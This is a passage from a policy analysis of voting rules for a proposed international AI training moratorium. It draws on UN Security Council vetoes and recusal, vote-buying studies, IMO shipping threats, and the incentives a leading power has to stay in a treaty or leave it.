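Adding one partner to the frontier group is enough to remove the rival's veto. Adding all six also removes it, but leaves the other group with no country that stands to gain. The twelve countries left there could then judge the risk without a share in the benefits, and the applicant would have to win some of them over. If the drafters had to have a wide frontier group, they would do best to include the likely beneficiaries of exemptions as well as the states with developers.

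### Who decides when a country changes group

The ozone treaty also divided its members into two groups. A member belonged to the developing group if it was a developing country, a term the treaty did not define, and used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. At the London meeting, a delegate from a developing country outside the treaty said his country's consumption placed it awkwardly between the two groups.

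The consumption limit applied only until 1 January 1999. After that, a country could no longer lose its place in the developing group by consuming too much, and in practice countries have changed groups by choice, as Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus and Romania did when they asked to leave. China is still in the group, although it now has the world's second-largest economy. The other members have tolerated this, partly because one country more or less makes little difference to a group of 147.

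Adding a third country to a group of two would end both members' vetoes. If the frontier group decided on its own membership, either the United States or China could keep everyone else out. If all the members decided by majority, they could add an American ally and so end China's veto, much as a majority of the IAEA's Board once replaced South Africa with Egypt. A secretariat could apply a fixed test, such as whether a company in the country had trained a model above a certain size. But then a government could gain a lot of voting power by building up a frontier developer, the same incentive that makes compute a poor basis for votes.

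Under a moratorium, a French company would need an exemption to train a frontier model lawfully. With a fixed test, granting the exemption would also put France in the frontier group. Because this would affect their own vetoes, the United States and China might refuse the request even if the training run were safe.

One way to avoid this would be to require approval from three-quarters of the frontier group instead of a majority. If a third country joined, all three would have to agree, because three-quarters of three is 2.25. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, and the third country would gain one. If a fourth country joined, three votes would be enough, so no single country would have a veto.

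The drafters could also fix the groups on the day the treaty took effect and review them after, say, five years. A French exemption would not change anyone's vote before the review. But if France became a leading developer during that time, it would still have one vote among 191, and the United States and China would keep their vetoes even if one of them had fallen behind.

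## Vetoes, and whether the applicant may vote on its own request

A double majority gives the United States and China a veto only while no other country joins their group. A treaty could make the veto more secure by naming both countries, as the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council. Each could then stop the other's training runs, or the two could agree to approve each other's. If the treaty weighted votes by compute and gave nobody a veto, the United States could approve its own requests. The usual remedy is recusal, which bars a member from voting on a matter in which it is a party.

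### The bargain of 1945

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each member of the Security Council has one vote. When the Council had eleven members, any seven could decide a question of procedure, such as what to put on the agenda, but all other decisions needed seven votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Since the Council grew to fifteen members in the 1960s, both kinds of decision have needed nine votes instead of seven.

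A permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a decision only by voting against it. The Soviet delegate boycotted the Council from January to August 1950 over who should represent China, and the other members adopted resolutions on the war in Korea in his absence. The Soviet Union called the resolutions illegal, but other governments answered that an absence did not count as a vote against them, according to *Article 27*, the United Nations' record of its early practice.

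Every member of the council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a veto, and by 1936 the council had fifteen members. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that only the great powers would have a veto in the UN. When smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, those three governments and China defended the rule in a joint statement. They argued that even an investigation could eventually lead to military action. The great powers would have the main responsibility for that action, they said, and nobody could expect them to accept it because of a decision they had opposed.

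They also made clear that there would be no UN without the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research organisation Security Council Report. The threat was credible because the United States had never joined the League of Nations, and President Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have accepted the Charter without a veto.

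The case for the veto is that a vote cannot make a great power obey. If the Council could order sanctions or force against the United States or Russia, the order would probably fail or lead to a much larger war. A veto stops the Council from acting, which may be safer.

Some governments at San Francisco replied that the veto violated sovereign equality, and that a fixed list of permanent members would stop the UN from adapting as power shifted. The UN's history since then supports the second objection. France and Britain have not cast a veto since 1989, India has never had veto power, and the list cannot change unless all five permanent members ratify the amendment.

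The veto also lets a permanent member protect itself and its friends. According to Security Council Report, the five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 94 by the United States. Russia and China vetoed a draft about the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026 (UN News' *Security Council* (2026)). The totals leave out drafts that governments dropped or weakened because a permanent member threatened to block them.

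A country needs a veto most when it expects to lose votes. The United States did not cast one in the UN Security Council until 1970, because most of the other members usually sided with it. After decolonisation changed the UN's membership, the United States used its veto more than any other member. At first, China would probably need a veto over training exemptions more than the United States would, since many of the other countries with AI industries are American allies, but the United States could not count on that lasting.

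The 1945 argument for vetoes fits the enforcement of a moratorium better than it fits exemptions, because outvoting the United States or China would not make either of them shut down a data centre. An exemption does not order anyone to do anything, so a veto over exemptions would instead serve to stop a rival from gaining a lead with the treaty's permission. Cooperation in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt depends on that assurance, which does not require a veto over anything else.

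### How the United States used a veto to win an exemption

A wider veto can be used to get an exemption, as the United States showed in 2002. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, was due to begin work on 1 July. The United States had not joined, but the court could still try Americans for crimes committed in a member country, such as Bosnia. The US government wanted immunity for Americans on UN peacekeeping missions.

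On 30 June the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN police mission in Bosnia. Thirteen members voted for the renewal and Bulgaria abstained. The United States was using the mission as leverage and did not object to the mission itself, which had about 1,500 police officers, only a few dozen of them American. It also threatened to block other peacekeeping operations as they came up for renewal.

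The Council kept the mission going with two short extensions while it negotiated. On 12 July all fifteen members voted for resolution 1422. In it they asked that, for twelve months, the court open no cases against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court, unless the Council decided otherwise. They also declared that they intended to renew the request every year. They extended the Bosnia mission the same day.

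The United States had wanted permanent immunity but got one year. In June 2003 the Council renewed the exemption by twelve votes, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In 2004 the United States asked again, weeks after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Secretary-General Kofi Annan publicly advised against renewing it. The United States could not get the nine votes it needed, withdrew its draft on 23 June and let the exemption lapse.

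A member with a veto can block a decision, but it still needs other members' votes to pass one. The United States could have started vetoing peacekeeping missions again, but this time it chose not to. It had more success with narrower requests. The Council's resolutions on Liberia in 2003 and Sudan in 2005 gave countries outside the court sole jurisdiction over their own personnel there, with no end date.

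A leading power with a veto over a moratorium's budget or inspections could use the same method, blocking money for the inspectors until the others granted its exemption. Drafters could give the United States and China a veto over exemptions and still prevent this by letting a majority decide routine business, including the budget and inspections. An end date on the exemption would help less than it did in 2004, because a developer could finish its training run in the first year and keep the model.

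### A council of two

MIRI's draft of November 2025 gives the United States and China each a veto over nearly every decision. The coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries, sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body. It does all this by consensus, so either country can block a decision. Each can also veto decisions by the technical body, which tracks chips and checks training runs.

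The technical body, rather than the Council, would grant exemptions. It could authorise runs above 1e24 FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations or medical technology, and the authorisation would stand unless the United States or China vetoed it. Neither country would have to vote in favour, so China could allow a harmless American experiment by not vetoing it.

The rival would have another chance to refuse at the data centre. Any run above 1e22 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either can withhold approval or require changes. The applicant has to give the technical body access to its training code and data, and the run may use only methods from an approved list. If a company had a new safety method, the technical body would have to add it to the list or include it in the exemption, and inspectors from the rival country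 would see how it worked. That might be good, since the rival would have less reason to refuse a run it could learn from.

The two inspectors would also have to approve medium-sized runs in every other member country, although such runs need no exemption. A French company that wanted to train a model with 1e23 FLOP would need both inspectors' signatures, while France would have no say over an American run ten times as large.

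Members outside the Council could ask for an inspection. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, where they could speak and see sensitive information but not vote. The draft has no conference of all members. The regular budget comes from the Council's members, so the others would not have to contribute to it. Staying out of the treaty would again mean losing access to large chip clusters.

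Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and those countries would have outsized influence whatever the agreement said. With only two governments to satisfy, the coalition could change its rules quickly as the technology developed. Because neither country trusts the other, each would use its own inspectors and intelligence services to check compliance, and would give up as little independence as possible. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other states.

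This is a reasonable account of what the two powers might accept. But like other arguments from capacity, it gives no reason why 191 other countries should have no vote on a risk to their own people, or why the two powers should decide on French training runs.

The draft lets the Council admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development, and leaves the choice of states to negotiation. But every new member would get a veto. If each member independently supported four out of five requests, a council of two would grant 64% of them, a council of five 33% and a council of fifteen under 4%. A larger council would bring back the League of Nations' unanimity rule, which the great powers rejected in 1945 as too easy to obstruct.

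According to MIRI's draft, the Executive Council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no board, so this must mean the board of the IAEA, which oversees inspections under the treaty. But that board decides by majority, and its other members outvoted China and Russia on Iran in 2026. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which the draft also cites, are a closer model because neither side could change them without the other's consent. Those treaties, however, limited only the two countries' own weapons, while MIRI's draft would restrict AI training everywhere.

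### Refusing or trading

If two countries each have a veto, the simplest result is that each refuses the other's requests. The moratorium would then be very strict, and useful safety experiments above the limit would not happen in either country.

The alternative is a trade. Suppose that a training exemption brings the applicant a gain G, costs its rival L in lost security, and costs everyone else H, mostly through the risk of an accident. The rival loses L from a single request and refuses it. If both countries have similar requests, though, each can approve the other's and come out ahead by G − L. They will want to trade whenever

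G > L

but the world as a whole gains only if

G > L + H

If G is 10, L is 6 and H is 8, each of the two countries gains 4 from the trade. The rest of the world loses 16, for a net loss of 8. The trade still goes through because the countries that lose from it have no vote. L may also be smaller when both countries train at once, since neither gets ahead, so a trade could be easier to agree on than a single exemption. A series of matched exemptions would keep the balance between the two powers while the models in both countries became more dangerous.

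Trading is not always bad. If the experiments are safe and everyone learns from them, H is small or even negative, and a trade may be the only way to get them approved.

Members of the Security Council have traded votes in this way over the admission of countries to the UN. From 1946 the Soviet Union vetoed many countries that the West supported, and the Western majority refused to give the Soviet Union's candidates the seven votes they needed. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a government could not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of another. The two sides made such a bargain anyway in December 1955, and sixteen countries joined on the same day. The bargain was good for the UN, but it suggests that a ban on trading exemptions would be hard to enforce, since governments can always give another reason for their votes.

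A double majority would be a better protection, since any trade would also need the votes of 96 other governments.

Another gap in MIRI's draft is that a country suspected of hosting a violation can vote on whether its site is inspected. Because these inspections need consensus, the United States could veto an inspection of an American data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, has a much better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the country that requested it nor the country to be inspected can vote. No country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is uncertain how well the rule would work.

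### Mosul and the judge in his own suit

The rule that a party should not decide its own case is much older than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The classic authority in international law is a 1925 opinion on the border between Turkey and Iraq. Turkey and Britain, which administered Iraq, both claimed the province of Mosul. In the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne, they had agreed to let the League of Nations' council decide if they could not reach agreement themselves. Britain had a permanent seat on the council, Turkey would sit with it for this case, and the council normally required unanimity, so either country could have blocked a decision it disliked.

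The council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague what to do. The court answered that the council's decision would bind both countries, as Time reported that year, and that it had to be unanimous. The two countries could vote, but their votes would not count in deciding whether the council was unanimous. The court relied partly on "the well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit".

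In December 1925 the council gave Mosul to Iraq. Turkey rejected the decision at first, but accepted the border in a treaty the following year.

A critic on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, considers the court's use of the rule absurd. Article 15 of the League's Covenant excluded the parties' votes but dealt only with recommendations, and the court extended the exclusion to a binding decision with very serious consequences. Even the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who praised the opinion, admitted that it departed from the text.

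An AI treaty could avoid the legal objection by stating the rule openly, so that every member accepted it on joining. The applicant would also have less to complain about than Turkey, which stood to lose territory it claimed, because a state that loses a vote on an exemption remains under the same limit as everyone else.

### The duty to abstain at the Security Council

The UN Charter states such a rule explicitly, but governments have mostly ignored it. Article 27(3) requires any Security Council member, permanent or elected, to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. The requirement does not cover sanctions or the use of force, so the permanent members kept their veto over anything that could seriously hurt them.

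In the early years some governments complied. India and Pakistan abstained from every vote on their own dispute while they were on the Council, and Britain abstained in a case against Albania. But Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) found that only six countries had ever acknowledged the duty by abstaining, most recently Argentina in 1960. One scholar counted 16 cases between 1952 and 1990 in which members broke the rule.

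The first difficulty was deciding when the rule applied. In 1946 Syria and Lebanon complained about French and British troops in their territory, and the Council had to determine whether this was a "dispute" or merely a "situation". If that was a question of substance, France and Britain could veto a finding that there was a dispute and so keep their right to vote on the complaint. The members never settled the point. France and Britain agreed to abstain but did not concede that they had to.

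Members also disagreed about who counted as a party to a dispute. In 1951 Israel complained that Egypt was stopping ships bound for Israel from using the Suez Canal. Egypt pointed out that France, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States had sent it similar complaints, and argued that all five should abstain. They replied that only Israel and Egypt were parties, that the Council was not a court and most disputes would affect some of its members, and that Egypt's reading would paralyse it. Without the five, only six of the Council's eleven members could have voted, and a resolution needed seven votes. All five voted, and the resolution against Egypt's restrictions passed.

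By 2014 the rule had almost fallen out of use. Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid, and nobody on the Council said it should have abstained. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, note that the draft urged a peaceful resolution of "this dispute", which placed it within the rule. In 2016 Ukraine complained that members continued to "blatantly" ignore the duty to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have kept quiet to avoid future challenges to their own votes.

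Countries have tried to revive the rule. In 2024 world leaders called for full adherence to it in the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration. In November 2025 nine countries outside the Security Council called for it at the Council's yearly debate on its working methods. One of them, Switzerland, spoke for a group that included two Council members, but no Council member raised the rule in its own statement. Ecuador again asked for the rule to be respected in a General Assembly debate in 2026, according to a UN transcript.

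Recusal would be easier to apply to training exemptions. The applicant's name is on the request, so nobody would have to decide whether there was a dispute. The treaty could let the secretariat automatically leave the applicant's votes out of the count, as the court did in the Mosul case, instead of relying on the applicant to abstain.

Recusal would also have a different effect here, because an applicant for an exemption wants its request to pass and would lose its votes in favour, while a permanent member that is party to a dispute usually wants to stop a resolution and loses its veto. On MIRI's two-country council, recusal would change nothing, because the applicant would never object to its own run and the rival could still veto the request. With 193 equal votes, recusal would remove only one. It matters most where votes are weighted by compute, because the applicant may have a majority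 by itself.

### Leaving out the applicant's votes

In the eight-member council from the calculations on compute, the United States has 72 votes, China has 10 and the other six members have 3 each. If an exemption needs a simple majority and everyone votes, the United States decides every request alone, including its own.

Now suppose that the United States makes a request and its votes do not count. The remaining members have 28 votes, so 15 are enough. They can reach that number in two ways:

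- China votes in favour, together with at least two of the six.
- China votes against, and at least five of the six vote in favour.

China is decisive when two, three or four of the six are in favour, which happens in 50 of the 64 ways they can vote. Each of the six is decisive in 10 combinations, five where China and exactly one other member are in favour, and five where China is against and exactly four of the others are in favour. That makes 50 + 60 = 110 decisive votes in total, so on the Penrose–Banzhaf index China has 45% of the voting power and each of the six has 9%.

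If China is the applicant, the other members have 90 votes and need 46. The United States has 72, so it decides alone. The same happens when one of the six applies:

| Applicant, whose votes do not count | Votes needed | United States | China | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than half of 28 | – | 45% | 9% |
| United States | Two-thirds of 28 | – | 41% | 10% |
| China | More than half, or two-thirds, of 90 | 100% | – | 0% |
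| One of the six | More than half, or two-thirds, of 97 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under recusal, the United States could therefore no longer approve its own runs, but it would still decide everyone else's alone. China would have considerable influence over American requests, but under a simple majority it could not block one that five of the six others supported. China seems unlikely to accept that, since the United States could refuse every Chinese request alone.

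A two-thirds rule would give China a veto over American requests. The members other than the United States have 28 votes, so approval would take at least 19, and the six members besides China have only 18. China's share of the voting power would still fall slightly, from 45% to 41%, because it would need three of those six on its side, instead of two, to get a request approved. China would lose the veto if just one of its ten votes went to the United States, because the six would then have two-thirds of the remaining 27 votes.

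With an 85% threshold, like the one that gives the United States its veto at the IMF, Washington could no longer approve a Chinese request alone and would need two of the six to join it. An American request would need China and five of the six, so the United States, which has the most chips, would find it hardest to get an exemption.

The treaty would also have to specify which votes the threshold is calculated from. If an exemption needed more than half of all 100 votes, including the excluded applicant's, no American request could pass, because only 28 votes would remain. The five governments raised this problem over Suez. The threshold should be a share of the votes that members are still allowed to cast.

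### Who else should step aside

A country might avoid recusal by letting another country apply. For example, an American company could plan its training run in a data centre in an allied country, and that country could make the request. If only the formal applicant were barred from voting, the United States could use its 72 votes to approve the run. To prevent this, the rule would have to exclude the country where the run takes place and the home countries of the developer and its owners.

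A treaty could go further and exclude every country that expects to benefit. In the invented treaty with twenty members, the applicant has 70% of the compute, its six partners 12%, its rival 15% and the twelve other countries 3%. If votes are proportional to compute, the request passes with 82%. Without the applicant's votes, the partners have 12 of the remaining 30, or 40%, and the request fails. If the partners must also abstain because the applicant has promised them the finished model, 18 votes remain, and the rival decides alone because it has 15 of them.

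But the rival is not impartial either, since a refusal protects its position. By the logic of the Mosul opinion, it arguably should not vote on the request either. Excluding both would leave the decision to the twelve countries with the least to gain, which could ask independent experts for advice. This is probably the fairest panel available, but it could approve a run that the rival considered a threat to its survival, and the rival stays in the moratorium because it is assured that this cannot happen.

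The drafters could solve this by letting the rival keep a veto while requiring the votes in favour to come from countries with no share in the benefits. A double majority with recusal comes close to this. When the United States applied, China would be the only voter left in the frontier group, and a majority of the other states would still have to agree. The treaty would need to specify what happens if China abstains, because then nobody in that group would have voted. If an abstention let the decision through, as it does at the Security Council, China would have to vote against any run it wanted to stop.

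## Pressure, payments and exit

Recusal keeps an applicant's own votes out of the count, but the applicant can still offer other countries money for their votes, threaten to punish them, or threaten to leave the moratorium. Large countries have used all of these methods in other organisations. A voting rule can make them harder to use, but none of the rules discussed so far would prevent them.

### American aid to temporary members of the Security Council

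Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council go to temporary members, which serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Economists can therefore compare the aid a country receives while it has a vote on the council with what it receives before and after. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) did this in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* for developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They used 5,425 observations, each covering one country in one year, and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends.

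On average, a country received 59% more American aid while it was on the Council. This average is statistically weak (significant only at the 10% level), but the pattern across years is more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received essentially nothing extra in the quietest years and nearly 170% more in the busiest, when their votes probably mattered most. A typical member received about $16 million more a year overall and $45 million more in a busy year. Aid rose in the year a country won its seat and fell back soon after it left.

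The timing makes it unlikely that the Council seat merely drew attention to a country's needs, since those needs did not vanish when its two-year term ended. But the study cannot show that the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without it, and most resolutions pass unanimously. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2019) came closer in *The Dirty Work-Hypothesis*, using records of actual votes from 1960 to 2015. They found that American allies received more direct US aid when they voted with the United States. They argue that when the American public is wary of a country, the US government uses IMF loans for such favours instead.

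A temporary member's vote on the UN Security Council can be worth buying because a resolution needs nine votes, so the five permanent members need four others even if they all agree. A government may also pay for a larger majority than it needs because it makes the decision look more legitimate. Indices of voting power can miss these reasons. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation with the Shapley–Shubik index that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2%, which would make a temporary member's vote hardly worth buying.

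The council in the If Anyone Builds It draft would also have ten elected members with two-year terms, so an applicant would know whose votes it needed and for how long. Paying members might still not secure their votes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States reportedly promised UN Security Council members rich rewards for their support, but a resolution to authorise the invasion never came to a vote.

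### Japanese aid and whaling votes

The International Whaling Commission offers better evidence on votes, because its members have argued about the same question for decades. *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel, 2015) compares votes from 1991 to 2006 with aid from 1982 to 2006. Japan led the countries in favour of whaling, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France always opposed it. Dippel could therefore check whether Japan's aid to a country rose when that country joined the pro-whaling side, and whether aid from the other three donors fell.

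Japanese aid was about $9 per person higher one year after a country joined Japan's side, and $18 higher from the second year on. For comparison, Japan gave the average recipient about $7 per person. Aid did not rise before the country joined, which suggests that it was a reward.

Aid from the three opponents of whaling fell by a similar amount, but the decline began up to four years before a country joined Japan's side. In the full sample, the drop disappears once Dippel allows for this earlier trend. The three donors may have punished countries for their votes, or countries that were already losing Western aid may have turned to Japan.

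Dippel acknowledges that the study relies on a correlation between aid and votes, with no outside event that changed one of them at random. The results for Japan also depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands, including Dominica, Grenada and Antigua. Aid per person looks large there because the populations are small, but the total cost of each vote is low. Dominica has about 70,000 people, so $18 per person comes to roughly $1.3 million a year. At that rate, twenty votes would cost about $25 million, a very small sum for a frontier developer's home government.

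Japan still never came close to the large majority it needed to end the moratorium on whaling. In 2006 its side won a simple majority for a declaration, but this had no practical effect. A high threshold therefore seems a better defence than appealing to members' honesty. Japan could also recruit new voters, because any country could join the commission for a modest fee, as landlocked Mongolia and Mali did. If nearly every state belonged to an AI moratorium from the start, an applicant for an exemption would have few new voters to recruit.

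Dippel suggests replacing one vote per country with a double majority that also counts population, which would make the votes of small islands less useful to a buyer. A secret ballot is another option, since a buyer could not check how a country it had paid voted. Japan itself proposed one every year from 2001 to 2006. But citizens could not check their government's vote either, which seems a serious drawback when the decision might endanger them.

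### Threats over shipping emissions

The United States recently used threats in the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency that regulates shipping and gives its members equal votes. In April 2025 IMO members voted 63 to 16 to approve draft rules that would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a limit. They planned to adopt the rules formally in October.

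The US government said in August that it would retaliate against countries that supported the rules. AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reported that it threatened sanctions and other penalties a week before the October vote. Private warnings went further, according to nine diplomats who spoke to the *New York Times* for Friedman, Bearak and Smialek's *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors might no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats were told that they might be banned from the United States. The administration denied threatening or intimidating individual diplomats, but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

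On 17 October 2025 the members voted on a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year. According to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*, 57 countries voted to postpone, 49 voted to continue, and 29 abstained or were absent. The motion would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it. The threats plausibly changed at least that many votes, but some governments had reservations of their own, and nobody has published a count of those that gave in.

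Washington kept up the pressure in 2026 with a draft State Department cable that called for an end to work on the rules before any new discussion began, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. The rules survived talks in September largely intact, as Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*. But at the meeting that ended on 4 December 2026, the members agreed on the outline of a new text instead of holding the postponed vote. They will negotiate the new text in April 2027.

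Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the new outline would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund for poorer countries. It also leaves the new emission targets open and would delay the start of the rules from 2027 to 2029. Most members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, still supported the original rules. Tuvalu, which wanted a stronger charge from the start, may take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

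The United States had one vote throughout. But it only had to stop a new rule, whereas an applicant for a training exemption has to get a request approved. If approval needed two-thirds of all members, frightened governments could not help the applicant by abstaining. The applicant would have to pressure them into voting in favour, and they would find that harder to explain at home than an abstention.

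### Consensus and bargaining power in trade talks

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote in December. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that he said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to carry out. His concern is reasonable, but seeking unity gives more influence to countries that can hold out.

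*In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, a 2002 article by the political scientist Richard Steinberg, argues that the United States and the European Community set the agenda in trade talks, even though the members of the GATT, and later of the WTO, usually decided by consensus and any of them could in principle block an agreement. The two worked out a text between themselves, then with a small circle of other countries, and presented it to everyone else late in the talks. Their power came from the size of their markets, because losing access to those markets would hurt a small country far more than losing a small country's market would hurt them.

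The clearest case is the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO in 1994. Many developing countries did not want its new rules on patents and services. In an earlier round, they had declined to sign the agreements they disliked. This time, the United States and the European Community put all the agreements into a single package. After joining the WTO, they withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their obligations under it to any country that remained only in GATT. A country that refused the package would therefore lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

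Steinberg called the result "organized hypocrisy", borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. The large powers kept the consensus rule because it made the results look legitimate and let them learn from objections what weaker countries would tolerate. The rule still has some force. Developing countries refused to agree at the WTO's meeting in Cancún in 2003, and the round of talks that began in 2001 never produced the broad agreement its members had planned.

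The United States and China could use the Uruguay method on a moratorium. If the other members kept refusing exemptions, the two could write a new treaty with looser rules, leave the old one together and offer access to their AI systems only to countries that followed. Equal votes in the old treaty would then give the remaining members very little influence.

### Acting alone as a bargaining advantage

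A country that can leave may not have to, because the threat of leaving may get it most of what it wants. The political scientist Erik Voeten modeled this formally in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001). His model explains why other permanent members of the Security Council might accept American proposals that they could veto.

The model places possible decisions on a line. In an invented example, 0 means no action, the superpower wants 10, and another member with a veto prefers 2. If a veto means nothing happens, this member will accept any proposal up to 4, which is as far from 2 as 0 is. Now suppose the superpower can act alone and would produce an outcome of 8. A veto would then lead to 8 instead of 0, so the other member will accept anything up to 8. The superpower can get almost the same result as it would by acting alone, with the Council's approval and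 a lighter burden.

The superpower may have to act alone if the others think it is bluffing, or if they prefer a public veto to a humiliating compromise. In theory, it should never have to if everyone knows what it is able and willing to do. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia and China would have vetoed it. After the bombing ended, the Council agreed on a UN administration for Kosovo.

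Under a moratorium, an applicant's ability to train without permission may matter more than its share of the votes. A refusal would stop the training run only if the other members could enforce it, for instance by controlling the chips. Verification and enforcement would therefore increase small states' voting power more than extra votes would.

### The seat the United States never took

Members of an organisation can also try to keep a powerful country in by changing the voting rules. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters, under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Reagan refused to sign the convention, partly because it did not guarantee the United States influence over mining decisions. In 1994 governments rewrote its mining provisions, largely to satisfy the United States.

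The authority's Council has 36 members. Four seats are for major consumers of the minerals, four for major investors in seabed mining, four for major exporters, six for developing countries with special interests and 18 for a fair spread across regions. One of the consumer seats is reserved for the United States, which only has to join to claim it, because it had the largest economy when the convention took effect in 1994.

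If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision on a question of substance needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The consumers, investors and exporters are each a chamber, and the developing countries in the other two groups together form the fourth. A two-two split among the consumers would not block a decision, although Forethought summarises the rule as requiring a majority in each chamber. To block a decision, the United States would need two of the other three consumers to join it.

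The rule for mining applications favours the applicant much more. If the authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore get a plan approved even if the other 34 members want to reject it, because their chamber then has no majority against it. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days. A similar rule for training exemptions would make the experts' recommendation almost final.

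These concessions persuaded President Clinton, who sent the treaty to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators voting, and in 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 of the 100 senators, enough to block it. Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting, which seems too simple because opponents also objected to sharing mining revenue and to giving an international body authority over American companies. An AI moratorium would face the same obstacle in the Senate, even if American diplomats liked its voting rule.

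The United States has since acted outside the authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. The authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no country may authorise such mining alone. The United States replies that a country outside the convention is not bound by its mining rules. In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration finished a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights in one step, and The Metals Company filed a new application.

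The reserved seat and the chambers gave the United States considerable protection inside the authority but did little to increase the disadvantages of staying outside.

### When a leading power would stay

A leading power will stay in a moratorium only if membership is worth more than leaving, even after the council has refused some of its requests. A simple version of this condition is

S + gE > W − P

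S is what the country gains from other members' restraint, especially its rival's. E is the value of all the exemptions it wants, and g is the share of that value the council grants. W is what it would gain from training freely after leaving, allowing for the risk that rivals would do the same. P is what it would lose from any punishment for leaving. The smallest g that would keep the country from leaving is therefore (W − P − S) / E.

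Suppose that S is 6, E is 10, W is 12 and P is 3. The other rows each change one number:

| Situation | Changed value | Share of requests it must win to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | – | More than 30% |
| Nobody would punish it for leaving | P = 0 | More than 60% |
| It suspects its rival of secret training | S = 2 | More than 70% |
| Chip suppliers and foreign customers would cut it off | P = 7 | None |
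| Its rival would certainly resume training too | W = 8 | None |

In the last two cases, the country would stay even if the council refused every request. The numbers are invented, but they show why any voting rule can be safe for a leading power in some circumstances and unsafe in others. A council with equal votes could work if leaving would make the leading powers much worse off. Even a council that gave them a large share of the votes could fail if they did not trust each other.

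Control of the chip supply could make leaving a treaty more damaging, though mostly in the long run. An embargo could cut off the United States' supply of new advanced chips, but the chips it already has would keep working. Export controls already impose on China part of the penalty that a treaty might threaten. Offering China monitored access to foreign chips as a benefit of membership might be more effective, because it would lose that access if it left.

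Governments could use market access in a similar way, by agreeing in advance to ban services built on an unlawfully trained model. Such pressure has kept countries in agreements before. Dippel cites an earlier study which concluded that Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union would have opted out of the whaling moratorium if they had not feared trade restrictions and the loss of fishing rights. But the United States applied much of that pressure, and the shipping vote makes it doubtful that other countries would dare to do the same to the United States.

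Fear of the rival is probably the strongest reason to stay in the agreement. If Washington expected China to resume training as soon as the United States left, leaving would bring only a short lead and a more dangerous race. This fear deters exit only while each side can see that the other is complying, so inspections support the voting rule as well as the ban. The new US–China dialogue on AI might help, but it does not yet provide inspections.

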